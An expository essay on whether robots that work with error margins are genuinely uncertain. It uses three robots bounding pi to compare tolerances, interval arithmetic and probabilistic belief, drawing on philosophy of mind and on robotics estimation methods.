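# Whether a robot's error margins are genuine uncertainty or only programmed tolerances

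## The question, and three robots that hold pi within bounds

Machines that act on numbers have to allow for error. A delivery robot stops when it is close enough to its goal, and a weather program attaches a percentage to tomorrow's rain. People readily call such machines unsure, as they would a person who said "about sixty metres" or "probably". It is a question in the philosophy of mind whether that description is ever true of the machine itself, or only of the people who built it and read its output. It is also an engineering question, because machines can store a margin of error in different ways. Pi is a useful test case because its value never changes, so any doubt about it has to belong to someone or something other than the number.

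### A wheel, a line and 100 turns

Take a robot with a wheel 0.2 m across. The wheel makes exactly 100 turns along a straight track without slipping, and the robot must then say whether it has passed a line 62.9 m from the start. Each turn carries it forward by the wheel's circumference, which is pi times 0.2 m, so it has travelled 20 times pi, about 62.83 m. It is some 7 cm short. Everything in the set-up is exact apart from the robot's figure for pi, and since 62.9 is 20 × 3.145, the whole question comes down to whether pi is at least 3.145. (It is 3.14159...)

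Suppose engineers build this robot in three ways.

The tolerance robot stores pi as 3.14. It computes 20 × 3.14 = 62.8 m, compares that with 62.9 m and reports "arrived", because its designer programmed it to accept anything within 0.1 m of the line. A tolerance is a range of deviation that a designer or a rule accepts. It determines which results pass and gives no information about what is true. "Arrived" here means "near enough", and it is false as an answer to whether the robot has passed the line. The gap is exactly 0.1 m, so "within" has to include the limit, and the robot should count in whole millimetres. As Hayes (2003) notes in *A Lucid Interval*, an introduction to computing with bounds, 1/10 has no exact binary form. A program working in metres can find a gap slightly above or below 0.1, depending on the order of its steps.

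The interval robot stores two numbers, 3.14 and 3.15, as guaranteed bounds on pi. It multiplies both by 20 and gets a distance somewhere in [62.8, 63.0]. The line lies inside that range, so the robot could have passed it or fallen short, and it answers "undetermined". The interval doesn't assign probabilities to the values within it, not even equal ones.

The probability robot starts from the same range, 62.8 to 63.0 m, and spreads a total weight of 1 evenly over it. Such an assignment of weights is a probability distribution. Half of the range, from 62.9 to 63.0 m, is at or beyond the line, so the robot answers "50%".

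Such bounds are ordinary in robotics. *AdaptiveToleranceGoalChecker*, part of the widely used navigation package Nav2, counts a goal as reached once the robot is within a set distance of it, by default 0.10 m. Giuseppe Calafiore's *Set-Membership Localization via Range Measurements* (2026) describes a method similar to the interval robot's. It locates an object from its measured distances to known points, assuming only that each measurement error stays within known limits. If a laser range finder is accurate to within 3 cm either way, for instance, each reading confines the object to a ring 6 cm thick, and the object must lie where the rings overlap. Calafiore avoids probabilities because engineers often know the limits of a sensor's error but not how the errors are distributed within them, and because a safety-critical system may need a guarantee that holds for every error within those limits.

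The tolerance robot also works within the bounds 3.14 and 3.15, though nobody wrote them into it. If an engineer replaced its stored figure for pi, it would still report "arrived" for any figure from 3.14 to 3.15, and for no other. An observer who tested this could fairly say that the robot treats pi as lying between 3.14 and 3.15. The same description fits the interval robot, which stores the two numbers, and the probability robot, which stores the numbers and a weighting. So all three can seem unsure about pi, but it is not obvious what would make any of them actually unsure.

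Hayes gives a similar military example. A soldier may fire a missile only if the target is within 5 km, and the computer reports a distance of [4, 6] km. Hayes compares this to a forecast of a 50% chance of rain: both may accurately reflect "our true state of knowledge", but neither helps much with the decision. "Our" refers to the people reading the output, as does "you" when Hayes writes that with intervals "at least you know how much you don't know". An interval can be an excellent record of human ignorance without the computer being ignorant of anything.

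Hayes's half-serious remedy is to let the machine compute with intervals, then report a single value picked at random from the last one. If the interval robot did this, with every value equally likely, it would answer "passed" on about half the runs and "not passed" on the rest. A single answer would be poor evidence of what goes on inside the robot, because it would show no doubt even though the robot's memory still held the same two bounds.

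### Belief, credence, representation, role

In philosophy, a proposition is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. "The robot has passed the line" and "pi lies between 3.14 and 3.15" also express propositions.

A belief is the state of taking a proposition to be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), this need not involve thinking about the proposition. Adults believe that they have heads, for example, but seldom think about it. So the fact that a robot doesn't ponder a proposition would not rule out its believing it. Philosophers disagree about what else belief requires.

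Belief in this sense is all or nothing, but people are more confident of some things than of others. In *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, the philosopher Elizabeth Jackson expects to go to the gym later today and expects the sun to rise tomorrow, with a confidence of about 0.8 in the first and 0.9999 in the second. The gym is less certain because motivation tends to fade as the day goes on. A credence is a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The traditional way to measure it is by betting. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in rain would pay up to 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains. Jackson treats this as a rough guide at best, since a person may have firm opinions and no wish to bet.

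Credences need not be exact numbers, as Jackson also stresses. A person might be somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8 confident that it will rain, which is a range of confidence in one proposition. The interval robot's [3.14, 3.15] can be mistaken for this kind of range, but it is a range of values for pi, and it does not by itself fix how confident anyone should be that pi lies in any particular part of it.

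A belief is not obviously just a high credence, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with a ticket in a fair lottery whose credence in losing is 0.9999 and who still regards the result as open. The same person may believe outright that their son is at school, with a credence well below that. If this is reasonable, we could not tell from finding the number 0.5 or 0.9999 in a machine whether the machine leaves a question open.

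A representation is a state that stands for something else and can therefore be accurate or inaccurate. The same encyclopedia entry imagines a robot that stores, in machine code, a sentence meaning that the chemical formula for water is H2O. When someone asks what water consists of, the robot retrieves the sentence and uses it to work out a reply. Philosophers who explain belief in terms of representations usually require that a stored item also be available for reasoning and action. If a technician stuck a label reading "pi is between 3.14 and 3.15" on the tolerance robot's casing, the label would represent a range to anyone who could read it, but it would not change how the robot runs.

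The label lacks a functional role, which is the pattern of what causes a state and what the state causes in turn, both inside the system and in its behaviour. Non-mental things can have functional roles too. A hard drive, for example, can be plastic or steel and can use magnetism or lasers, as long as it stores data and returns them on request. Functionalists hold that mental states are similar, so a state counts as a belief because of what it does, whatever it is made of. A functionalist about uncertainty would have to say what uncertainty does. Holding back an answer, looking for further information and changing course when some arrives all seem to be part of it. The interval robot, as described, does only the first of these, and the probability robot does nothing beyond printing a percentage.

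### When the data are open and the system is not

"It is uncertain whether the robot has passed the line" can mean that the available information leaves the question open or that the robot itself does. Rosa (2026), in *Can machines be uncertain?*, argues that these should be kept apart, and uses human cases to show that each can occur without the other. A person may be completely sure that there are intelligent aliens on some distant planet even though their evidence leaves the question open. Conversely, someone may have conclusive evidence that they can learn Italian and still doubt it.

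Rosa calls uncertainty of the system "subjective" and uncertainty in the information "epistemic", though many machine-learning researchers use "epistemic uncertainty" for roughly what Rosa means by "subjective". Rosa models the distinction on one that Stanley (2008) draws in *Knowledge and Certainty* between two senses of "certain": having the highest degree of confidence in something, and knowing it on the strength of one's evidence. A person can be certain in one sense without being certain in the other, but the two are connected. Moon, in *Certainty*, adopts Bob Beddor's proposal that something is certain, given a person's evidence, exactly when that person ought to be sure of it. By this standard, we can call the alien enthusiast rash and the would-be student of Italian too timid.

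It is easy to build a robot with this mismatch on purpose. If we also instruct the interval robot to report "passed" whenever its result is "undetermined", its bounds leave the question as open as before, but the robot acts as if it were settled. This is why, in Rosa's view, having a range in memory cannot be enough to make the machine uncertain.

It is harder to say what the robot's information is. An engineer could type in the bounds 3.14 and 3.15, but a robot could also calculate bounds for itself. The documentation of JuliaIntervals, a software project for this kind of arithmetic, does this with the infinite sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ..., which equals pi squared divided by 6. A program adds up the first N terms. The remaining terms total between 1/(N+1) and 1/N, which gives lower and upper bounds on the whole sum and therefore on pi. Twenty terms are enough to put pi between 3.140 and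 3.143, so the robot's distance is at most 62.86 m and the answer is "not passed". If information includes whatever a machine could work out from what it has, the question was never open for a robot with this method in its program. If it includes only the two stored numbers, the question was open until the robot had added up the twenty terms.

Being unable to revise a number is also different from being certain of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) gives the example of a mother who cannot give up the belief that her son is not a murderer, yet is tortured by doubt about it. The tolerance robot cannot revise its 3.14 because its program is rigid, and that rigidity is not evidence that the robot is certain of the value. For the same reason, a loose tolerance is not evidence that a robot has doubts.

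### Five questions inside one

"Is the robot really unsure?" runs together several questions that can have different answers.

1. What do the stored numbers mean? An interval can stand for one definite but unknown number somewhere between the bounds, or for the whole set of numbers between them. Hayes mentions both readings, and only the first has anything to do with not knowing. The probability robot raises a further problem, since its even weights go beyond what the bounds contain and somebody has to justify them.

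2. Does the machine represent uncertainty at all? One engineer may set the tolerance at 0.1 m out of doubt about pi, and another because nobody minds ten centimetres. The two machines would be identical. A shortened value proves as little. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory navigates between planets with pi cut off at 3.141592653589793, and Rayman (2016), in *How Many Decimals of Pi Do We Really Need?*, gives the reason: on a circle about 200 billion km around, the missing digits make a difference of about 1.5 cm. The value is good enough, and its users are in no doubt about the next decimal. Nav2 offers a harder case. If the robot stops getting closer to its goal for 15 control cycles in a row, the software will accept a position within 0.25 m in place of 0.10 m. The margin now responds to how things are going, but what it responds to is a lack of progress, which need not involve any doubt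 about position.

3. If there is a representation of uncertainty, is the robot's state a belief or a credence? That depends on what belief takes. The computer scientist John McCarthy was prepared to credit even a thermostat with beliefs, while Rosa asks for a state that does the characteristic work of uncertainty inside the whole system.

4. Is the meaning the machine's own? Marks on a ruler stand for centimetres because people use them that way, which philosophers call derived content. The 3.14 in the robot's memory may be no better off. The same digits in another program could be a price.

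5. Does the machine have to monitor its own state, or feel anything? Psychologists call the monitoring metacognition, when a system keeps track of its own cognitive states and uses the result to control what it does. Rosa denies that uncertainty needs it, on the ground that small children and animals can be uncertain without any thoughts about their own minds. Rosa also sets consciousness aside, since otherwise one would have to settle whether machines can be conscious before asking whether they can be unsure. Someone who thinks that doubt is essentially a feeling will refuse that shortcut. On such a view a robot could hesitate, recheck its figures and hedge its report without being unsure of anything.

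## Tolerances, error bounds and intervals

Engineers write "plus or minus" for several purposes, only some of which involve uncertainty. The table separates seven kinds of margin. Its entry for the statistical tolerance interval comes from Minitab's *What is a tolerance interval?*, a help page for a statistics program.

| Kind of margin | Example | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing tolerance: the sizes that a buyer or a rule accepts | A wheel must be 200 mm across, give or take 0.5 mm | Nothing. A wheel of 200.7 mm breaches it |
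| Dead band: the temperatures at which a thermostat leaves the heater as it is | The heater comes on below 19°C and goes off above 21°C | Nothing. A badly chosen band leaves the room uncomfortable or switches the heater too often |
| Measurement error bound: the most by which a reading can differ from the true value | A laser range finder is accurate to within 3 cm either way | One reading that is 4 cm out |
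| Rounding error: the difference between a number and a shorter one that stands in for it | 3.14 is about 0.0016 less than pi | A different answer to the subtraction |
| Statistical tolerance interval: a range that covers at least a stated share of a population, with a stated confidence | With 95% confidence, 99% of bottles will hold between 358 and 381 ml | Fewer than 99% of bottles within the range |
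| Confidence interval: a range for a fixed quantity, such as an average, from a method that captures it in a stated share of samples | The average bottle holds between 368 and 371 ml, at 95% confidence | An average outside the range |
| Guaranteed enclosure: two numbers between which a quantity must lie | Pi lies between 223/71 and 22/7 | A value outside the range |

The manufacturing tolerance and the dead band can't be false because neither is a claim about how things are. In ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012), a guide to checking goods against requirements, tolerance limits specify an interval of permissible values. A wheel that comes out at 200.7 mm, outside its limits, is faulty, but that doesn't make the drawing wrong.

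A tolerance can be badly chosen, but it is neither true nor false. A designer who allows 0.5 mm may falsely believe that 0.5 mm will do no harm, when a robot with one wheel of 199.5 mm and another of 200.5 mm might veer off course. Someone can also misreport a tolerance, by saying that the drawing allows 0.5 mm when it allows 0.3 mm. In both cases, the belief or report about the tolerance is false, not the tolerance itself. The tolerance robot's 0.1 m is also neither true nor false, though it would be a poor choice for a robot that has to stop at the top of a staircase.

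An inspector needs both a tolerance and an error bound. Suppose a caliper is accurate to within 0.1 mm and reads 200.45 mm for a wheel. The true width is between 200.35 and 200.55 mm, and the tolerance ends at 200.5 mm, so the inspector can't tell whether the wheel complies. An inspector who wants to be sure will accept only readings from 199.6 to 200.4 mm. A more accurate caliper would widen that range, but the tolerance would stay the same.

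Despite its name, a statistical tolerance interval is a claim about a population rather than a requirement. Young (2016) defines it as bounds that capture at least a specified proportion of a population at a given confidence level. A bottling plant could be right that 99% of its bottles hold between 358 and 381 ml and still break a contract that requires 370 ml in every bottle.

The percentage in a confidence interval describes the method. Someone who repeatedly samples the bottles will get a slightly different range each time, and about 95% of those ranges will contain the true average. If the true average is 372 ml, the range of 368 to 371 ml is wrong, but one miss doesn't show that the method is faulty. Laboratories also report "coverage intervals", which IAS (2022), a body that accredits them, defines as containing the true value with a stated probability, "based on the information available".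 Two laboratories with different information about the same wheel can therefore report different coverage intervals without either having made a mistake. A guaranteed enclosure allows no misses, so a single value outside it proves it wrong.

### Direction of fit

An example from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) shows the difference between a specification and a description. The philosopher John Searle retells it in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list that reads "beans, butter, bacon, and bread". A detective follows him and writes down everything he takes, so they leave with identical lists. Suppose both lists say "bacon" but the man actually took pork chops. The detective can correct the mistake by crossing out "bacon" and writing "pork chops", whereas the shopper has to change what is in the basket, as the Routledge Encyclopedia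 of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains.

Searle calls this a difference in direction of fit. Statements and descriptions should match the world, whereas the world should come to match orders and promises. For Searle, the same content can have either direction of fit, because an utterance's force determines how its content should relate to the world. Philosophers also apply the distinction to mental states. A belief should change to fit the facts, while a person with a desire tries to change the facts to fit it. A stored range can count as a belief only if it works like the detective's list, which should match what the shopper buys, whereas a tolerance works like the shopper's list, which the purchases should match.

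The stored numbers alone don't show whether a margin is a tolerance or an uncertainty. A wheel 1 m across has a circumference of pi metres, so a factory computer might store 3.14 and 3.15 as the limits for such wheels and reject one that measures 3.17 m. A robot might store the same two numbers as bounds on the circumference of the wheel it runs on. If that wheel measures 3.17 m, an engineer replaces the numbers rather than the wheel.

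The same figure often serves as both a manufacturing tolerance and a bound on a robot's uncertainty. Colle, Galerne and Jubert, in *Mobile Robot Localization based on a Set Approach using Heterogeneous Measurements*, locate a robot with sensors on board and around the home, and take the range of possible error for each measurement from the manufacturer's stated tolerance. Factory inspectors enforce that tolerance as a limit, and the robot's calculations depend on the sensors meeting it. If a sensor that should be accurate to 3 cm passes inspection with an error of 4 cm, the factory has breached its tolerance and the robot's interval for that measurement does not contain the true value.

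As described so far, the interval robot never checks its bounds on pi, 3.14 and 3.15, against anything and never changes them, so by itself it does neither the shopper's job nor the detective's. If the bounds were wrong, its engineers would have to correct them. The numbers describe pi only because people use them that way, at least until the robot can detect a wrong bound.

### Archimedes' bounds on pi

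Bounds on pi can be found without measuring any physical object. In the third century BC, Archimedes proved that pi lies between 223/71 (about 3.1408) and 22/7 (about 3.1429).

The proof compares a circle with regular polygons. A polygon inside the circle, with its corners on it, has a shorter perimeter than the circle. A polygon outside, with its sides touching the circle, has a longer perimeter. If the circle is 1 unit across, its circumference is pi, so the two perimeters are bounds on pi. Hexagons give 3 and 2√3, or about 3.464. Doubling the number of sides brings the bounds closer together. In modern notation, if the outer perimeter is A and the inner one is B, the new outer perimeter is A′ = 2AB/(A + B), and the new inner one is √(A′B). Archimedes doubled four times, from 6 sides to 96.

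The interval robot could use each pair of bounds to work out whether it has passed the line at 62.9 m. In the results below, lower bounds are rounded down and upper bounds are rounded up.

| Sides | Bounds on pi | Distance travelled (m) | Has it passed the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.0000 to 3.4642 | 60.00 to 69.29 | Undetermined |
| 12 | 3.1058 to 3.2154 | 62.11 to 64.31 | Undetermined |
| 24 | 3.1326 to 3.1597 | 62.65 to 63.20 | Undetermined |
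| 48 | 3.1393 to 3.1461 | 62.78 to 62.93 | Undetermined |
| 96 | 3.1410 to 3.1428 | 62.82 to 62.86 | No |

Archimedes' bounds on pi are slightly looser than 96-sided polygons allow, because he worked out square roots by hand and rounded inexact values in the safe direction. For the square root of 3, he used 265/153 where he needed a value that was not too high and 1351/780 where he needed one that was not too low.

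### Calculating with intervals

Interval arithmetic turns this way of working into rules that a computer can apply to any calculation. The Japanese mathematician Teruo Sunaga published much of it in 1958. According to *Interval analysis theory and applications* (2000), it attracted little attention until the American mathematician Ramon Moore wrote the first book on the subject, which grew out of a doctoral thesis. The basic rules are short:

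- Sum: [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d].
- Difference: [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c].
- Product: work out ac, ad, bc and bd. The smallest is the lower bound and the largest is the upper bound.
- Comparison: [a, b] is less than [c, d] if b is less than c. It is not less if a is at least d. Otherwise the answer is "undetermined".

If two quantities each lie in [3.14, 3.15], their sum lies in [6.28, 6.30]. The product rule uses all four products of the endpoints because some endpoints may be negative. Suppose a wheel 1 m across has made between one turn backwards and two turns forwards. Its position in metres lies in [−1, 2] × [3.14, 3.15]. The four products are −3.14, −3.15, 6.28 and 6.30, so the position lies in [−3.15, 6.30].

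The comparison rule gives the interval robot three possible answers: "undetermined" for the line at 62.9 m, "passed" for a line at 62.7 m and "not passed" for one at 63.1 m. *Proving the existence of loops in robot trajectories* (2017) similarly distinguishes "undeniable" loops in a robot's path from "doubtful" ones, where the same error bounds fit a path with one loop, two loops or none. An ordinary if-then-else instruction has only two branches, so a programmer has to decide what the machine does in the undetermined case.

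Computers keep a limited number of digits, and careless rounding can make an interval exclude the true value. The interval [3.14, 3.15] contains pi, and its square is [9.8596, 9.9225]. On a machine that kept one decimal place and rounded to the nearest, both ends would become 9.9, and pi squared, which is about 9.8696, would fall outside. Outward rounding moves the lower end down and the upper end up, giving [9.8, 10.0], which is wider than the exact interval but still contains pi squared. Kearfott and Hu explain that modern computers make this possible by letting a program control the direction of rounding.

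An interval for pi can be very accurate and still be false. Most software stores pi in a standard format, double precision, which holds about 16 significant digits. The stored value is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ less than pi. Over the robot's 100 turns, this causes an error of 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ m, roughly the width of a small atomic nucleus. An interval with the stored value at both ends would be false because it doesn't contain pi. To include pi, the program has to use the next number up in the format, about 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ higher, as the upper bound.

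Interval arithmetic can also give a range that is correct but needlessly wide. For example, pi lies in [3.14, 3.15]. Subtracting that interval from itself gives [3.14 − 3.15, 3.15 − 3.14], or [−0.01, 0.01], even though pi minus pi is 0. The subtraction treats the two intervals as if they belonged to unrelated quantities, so that one could be 3.15 while the other was 3.14. Dawood, a mathematician, describes this "interval dependency problem" as a main drawback of interval mathematics.

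Because of this, the robot may leave open a question that its information settles. Suppose the robot rolls forward for 100 turns and then back for 100 turns. If the program subtracts one distance from the other, it gets [62.8, 63.0] − [62.8, 63.0] = [−0.2, 0.2], so the robot can't tell whether it is back at the start, even though it is exactly there whatever the value of pi. This is another example of Rosa's distinction between uncertainty in the information and uncertainty of the system, because the answer is "undetermined" only because of how the program does the sum.

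Rewriting the sum as pi × (20 − 20) solves the problem, because pi now occurs only once and the answer is 0. More generally, Moore proved that interval arithmetic gives the exact range if each variable occurs only once in a formula, a result that Rohou (2026) applies to robot localization in *Contractor Filters*. If a formula can't be rewritten this way, a program can cut the interval into pieces. If it cuts [3.14, 3.15] into ten equal pieces and subtracts each from itself, every result is [−0.001, 0.001]. This range is a tenth as wide as the one without cutting, but it takes ten times the work to compute.

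### Combining sensors

In set-membership estimation, a program keeps every position that fits the error bounds on all its measurements. Calafiore's overlapping rings were a two-dimensional example, but the robot's position on its track has only one dimension.

Suppose the interval robot has a laser range finder accurate to within 3 cm, and a wall stands exactly 100 m from the start. The wheel turns put the robot's position in [62.8, 63.0]. The laser reads 37.15 m, so the wall is between 37.12 and 37.18 m away and the position is in [62.82, 62.88]. If both intervals are right, the robot must be where they overlap, which here is the whole laser interval. The line at 62.9 m lies beyond it, so the answer changes from "undetermined" to "not passed". Since the distance is 20 times pi, the robot can also work backwards from its position to narrow its bounds on pi to [3.141, 3.144].

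More sensors usually tighten the error bounds. Calafiore ran two-dimensional simulations with reference points scattered over a square 2,000 units wide and distance errors of up to 2%. The box guaranteed to contain the object extended an average of 43 units from its centre to its sides with three reference points, and 7 units with ten.

Now suppose the laser reads 36.90 m. This puts the robot in [63.07, 63.13], which doesn't overlap [62.8, 63.0]. Calafiore reasons that if the measurement model is right and every error stays within its bounds, the true position is in all the ranges, so they must overlap. At least one of the robot's assumptions is therefore false, but the mismatch doesn't show which. The wheel may have slipped, the laser may have erred by more than 3 cm, or the wall may not be at 100 m.

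Tolerances are different. If one customer wants wheels of 199 to 200 mm and another wants 201 to 202 mm, no wheel will satisfy both, but neither customer has made a false claim.

A non-empty intersection proves much less. If the laser read 37.05 m, it would put the robot in [62.92, 62.98] m, well inside the range from the wheel. The robot would report "passed", even though it was at about 62.83 m and the laser reading was off by 12 cm.

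Still, the robot can detect an empty intersection without help from its engineers. If its program then widens or discards a bound, the robot changes its numbers to fit the world, as the detective did. Calafiore proposes finding the smallest total widening that makes the ranges overlap. In the example the gap is 7 cm, and the robot could close it by widening either range by 7 cm, or one by 3 cm and the other by 4 cm. The size of the widening can help the user decide whether to repeat the measurements or carry on with looser bounds.

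Rohou instead assumes a limit on how many measurements in any consecutive run are wrong. If at most one range out of three is wrong, the robot must be somewhere that at least two of them cover. Suppose the wheel gives [62.8, 63.0] and two laser readings give [62.82, 62.88] and [63.07, 63.13]. Only [62.82, 62.88] is covered twice, so the answer is "not passed". The limit of one wrong range is a further assumption and could also be false.

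Rohou tested this method in simulations against a particle filter, which represents a robot's possible positions by many weighted guesses. In one test the robot measured its distance from a single beacon. One measurement in eight was 200 m too long. The other errors stayed within known bounds but could be biased to one side. With no bias, a particle filter with 100,000 guesses kept at least one guess within 5 m of the true position throughout 99% of runs. This fell to 61% when the bias was 15% of the error bound, and to zero when it was 35% or more. Rohou's filter kept the true position within its set in every run.

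The test suited Rohou's filter, because Rohou generated all the ordinary errors within that filter's bounds and gave the particle filter no way to estimate the lean. A set can also contain the true value because it is large. On a map with repeated terrain features, the set of possible positions covered about 30 square metres when the program had half a second to simplify it, and less than one square metre when it had a full second.

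Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical LiDAR-Inertial Odometry With On-Manifold Deterministic Protection Level*, tried set-membership estimation on real robots with a laser scanner and motion sensors. Their program calculated ellipsoids (stretched or flattened spheres) as bounds on the robot's position. In their experiments, the ellipsoids contained the true position 100% of the time. They point out that tests on recorded data can never cover every situation a robot will meet. Their own result is therefore good evidence for the robots and places they tried, but no guarantee for others.

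All these methods depend on the error bounds being true. Calafiore mentions bounds taken from calibration certificates and the physics of the sensor, but also from statistical models cut off at three standard deviations. If errors follow a normal distribution, about one reading in 370 falls outside those limits. With ten such sensors and independent errors, at least one reading will fall outside its "guaranteed" bounds in about one of every 37 rounds of readings.

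## Probability distributions over what a robot does not know

With the line at 62.9 m, the interval robot answers "undetermined" and the probability robot answers "50%". Moving the line shows how these answers differ. At 62.82 m the probability robot answers "90%", since nine tenths of its probability lies beyond the line, and at 62.98 m it answers "10%". The interval robot answers "undetermined" both times.

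### Choosing an action

The weights matter most when mistakes have different costs. Suppose the robot has to drop a parcel beyond the line. Dropping it short costs $9, and driving on after crossing costs $1. If the probability of having crossed is p, the expected cost is 9 × (1 − p) dollars for dropping the parcel now and p dollars for driving on. So the robot should drop the parcel only if p is above 0.9. At 50%, dropping it would cost $4.50 on average and driving on would cost $0.50.

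The interval robot has no p to put into this sum. It could instead compare the worst cases, $9 for dropping the parcel and $1 for driving on, and drive on. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) mentions this kind of rule, minimax, as an alternative to averaging. With the line at 62.801 m, 1 mm inside its range, the interval robot would still drive on, while the probability robot would put the probability of having crossed at 99.5% and drop the parcel. Whether the interval robot is too cautious depends on whether the probability robot's weights can be trusted.

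Bickford Smith and colleagues propose measuring uncertainty by the expected loss from the best available action. If the task is to name a single number and the loss is the squared error, this gives the variance, a standard measure of spread. With the parcel's costs as the losses, it gives $0.50 when p is 50% and $0.90 when p is 90%. The robot should pay at most these amounts to find out whether it has crossed, so the measure is useful for deciding when to take another reading. But it is an odd measure of doubt, because nobody is in more doubt at 90% than at 50%.

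### What an even spread assumes

The probability robot gets 50% because its engineer chose to spread the probability evenly between the bounds. The same bounds would also allow all the probability to lie near 3.14, or all near 3.15.

What counts as an even spread also depends on which quantity the engineer chooses. Suppose a robot has to cover 60 m at a steady speed of between 1 and 2 m/s, so the trip takes between 30 and 60 seconds. If the engineer spreads the weight evenly over the speeds, the robot has a 50% chance of going at least 1.5 m/s and so arriving within 40 seconds. If the engineer spreads it evenly over the times, that chance is only a third. The two distributions disagree even though both seem neutral and their bounds are equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports this argument from the philosopher Jake Chandler, along with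 a case from climate science in which the time ice stays in a cloud is inversely related to how fast it falls.

Because the robot's range is narrow, spreading the probability evenly over 1/pi instead of pi would only change its answer from 50% to 49.9%. The larger assumption is that the probability should be spread even roughly equally.

### "Belief" in probabilistic robotics

Roboticists use the word "belief" for a probability distribution. The standard textbook, *Probabilistic Robotics* (Thrun, Burgard and Fox, 2006), defines a robot's belief as the probability distribution over the possible states of the robot and its surroundings, given all its sensor readings and actions so far. The "state" might be the robot's position, or whether a door is open. Lecture slides from the University of Washington use the word the same way.

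A procedure called the Bayes filter keeps this distribution up to date. It alternates between two steps:

- Predict: b̄(x) = Σ p(x | u, x′) b(x′). For each possible new state x, the program goes through every old state x′, multiplies its weight by the probability that the action u leads from x′ to x, and adds up the results.
- Correct: b(x) = η p(z | x) b̄(x). The program multiplies the weight of each state by the probability of getting the reading z in that state. The factor η rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

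Thrun and colleagues describe a robot at a door. The robot starts by assigning equal probability to "open" and "closed". Its sensor reports "open" 60% of the time when the door is open and 20% of the time when it is closed. A push opens a closed door 80% of the time and leaves an open one open.

| Step | Probability that the door is open | States not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | Open, closed |
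| The sensor reports "open" | 0.75 | Open, closed |
| The robot pushes the door | 0.95 | Open, closed |
| The sensor reports "open" again | 0.983 | Open, closed |

The first reading gives weights of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for "open" and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for "closed", which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25. The last column shows the result for a program that keeps only a set of possible states, as in set-membership estimation. That set never changes, because no step rules out either state.

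Engineers often use the Kalman filter for quantities such as position. This Bayes filter stores its distribution as a normal (bell-shaped) curve, so it needs only a mean and a standard deviation. Suppose that on another run, with a wheel that may slip, the robot's wheel turns give a position of 62.9 m and its laser gives 63.1 m, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The filter moves its estimate a fraction of the way from the wheel figure to the laser figure. This fraction, the Kalman gain, is 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.5, so the new mean is 62.9 + 0.5 × (63.1 − 62.9) = 63.0 m. The new variance is (1 − 0.5) × 0.1² = 0.005, so the standard deviation is about 0.07 m, smaller than for either source alone. The probability that the robot has passed the line at 62.9 m rises from 50% to 92%.

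Neither the gain nor the new standard deviation depends on what the laser reads. If it had read 65.0 m, the filter would have put the robot at 63.95 m, a place that neither source supports, still with a standard deviation of 0.07 m. A person whose two sources were two metres apart would normally become less sure. The interval robot would have detected that its two ranges did not overlap. The basic filter does not test the gap between the expected and actual readings, which Thrun and colleagues call the innovation, but an engineer can add such a test.

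The word "belief" does describe something here that a bare percentage lacks. The distribution in a working filter changes to fit the readings, like the detective's list in Anscombe's supermarket, and it can affect where the robot goes. Thrun and colleagues describe a program that sends a robot on a longer route close to walls because the robot would lose track of its position in the open. Because that robot takes a longer route to get information, a functionalist has much more reason to attribute genuine uncertainty to it than to the interval robot or the probability robot.

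The definition, however, does not require any of this behaviour. Any correct calculation of the probabilities satisfies it, including the one printed in the textbook, even though a textbook has no beliefs. Thrun and colleagues also use "state of knowledge" as a synonym for belief, although knowledge in the ordinary sense has to be true and a robot's distribution can be badly wrong. They advise against accepting that the door is open at a probability of 0.983, since a collision might be expensive. Accepting it would be much closer to what philosophers mean by belief, while the filter's numbers are better candidates for credences.

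### A wrong constant is not noise

A Bayes filter's confidence is only as reliable as its assumptions. *Bayesian Filtering*, a set of lecture slides by Fox, lists independent noise and a perfect model among these assumptions, and a robot that uses the wrong value for pi violates both.

Suppose a programmer enters pi as 3.1466 instead of 3.1416. For a wheel 0.2 m in diameter, this error of 0.005 adds the same 0.001 m (0.2 × 0.005) to the robot's calculated distance on every turn. After 100 turns, the robot calculates that it has gone 62.93 m when it has gone 62.83 m, which is 0.1 m too high.

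Suppose the program treats this error as independent noise on every turn, with a standard deviation of 0.001 m. Independent errors partly cancel out, and their variances add, so the standard deviation after 100 turns is √100 × 0.001 = 0.01 m, a tenth of the real error. The robot would report a 99.9% probability of having passed the line at 62.9 m when it had not. The mismatch grows with distance. After 10,000 turns, the robot's position estimate would be off by 10 m, with a stated standard deviation of 0.1 m.

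A robot that made the trip 100 times and averaged the results would still get 62.93 m, and the close agreement between runs might look like accuracy. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) describes this as characteristic of systematic uncertainty, which persists even with infinite data unless someone corrects the underlying assumption.

Interval arithmetic handles shared errors better because it adds up the worst cases. Bounds of 1 mm either way on each turn grow to 0.1 m either way after 100 turns, which is just enough to cover the error from the wrong constant. Those bounds are far too loose for real noise, since 100 independent errors will almost never all reach their limit in the same direction.

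A better remedy is to make the wheel's circumference part of the state, so that the filter estimates it along with the position and can correct it using laser readings. Thrun and colleagues say that many such variables could be included in the state, but that engineers often leave them out to keep the calculation manageable. They report that Bayes filters are surprisingly robust to such omissions. As a rule of thumb, they say the omitted variables should have close to random effects. A wrong value of pi doesn't fit this rule, because it has the same effect every time.

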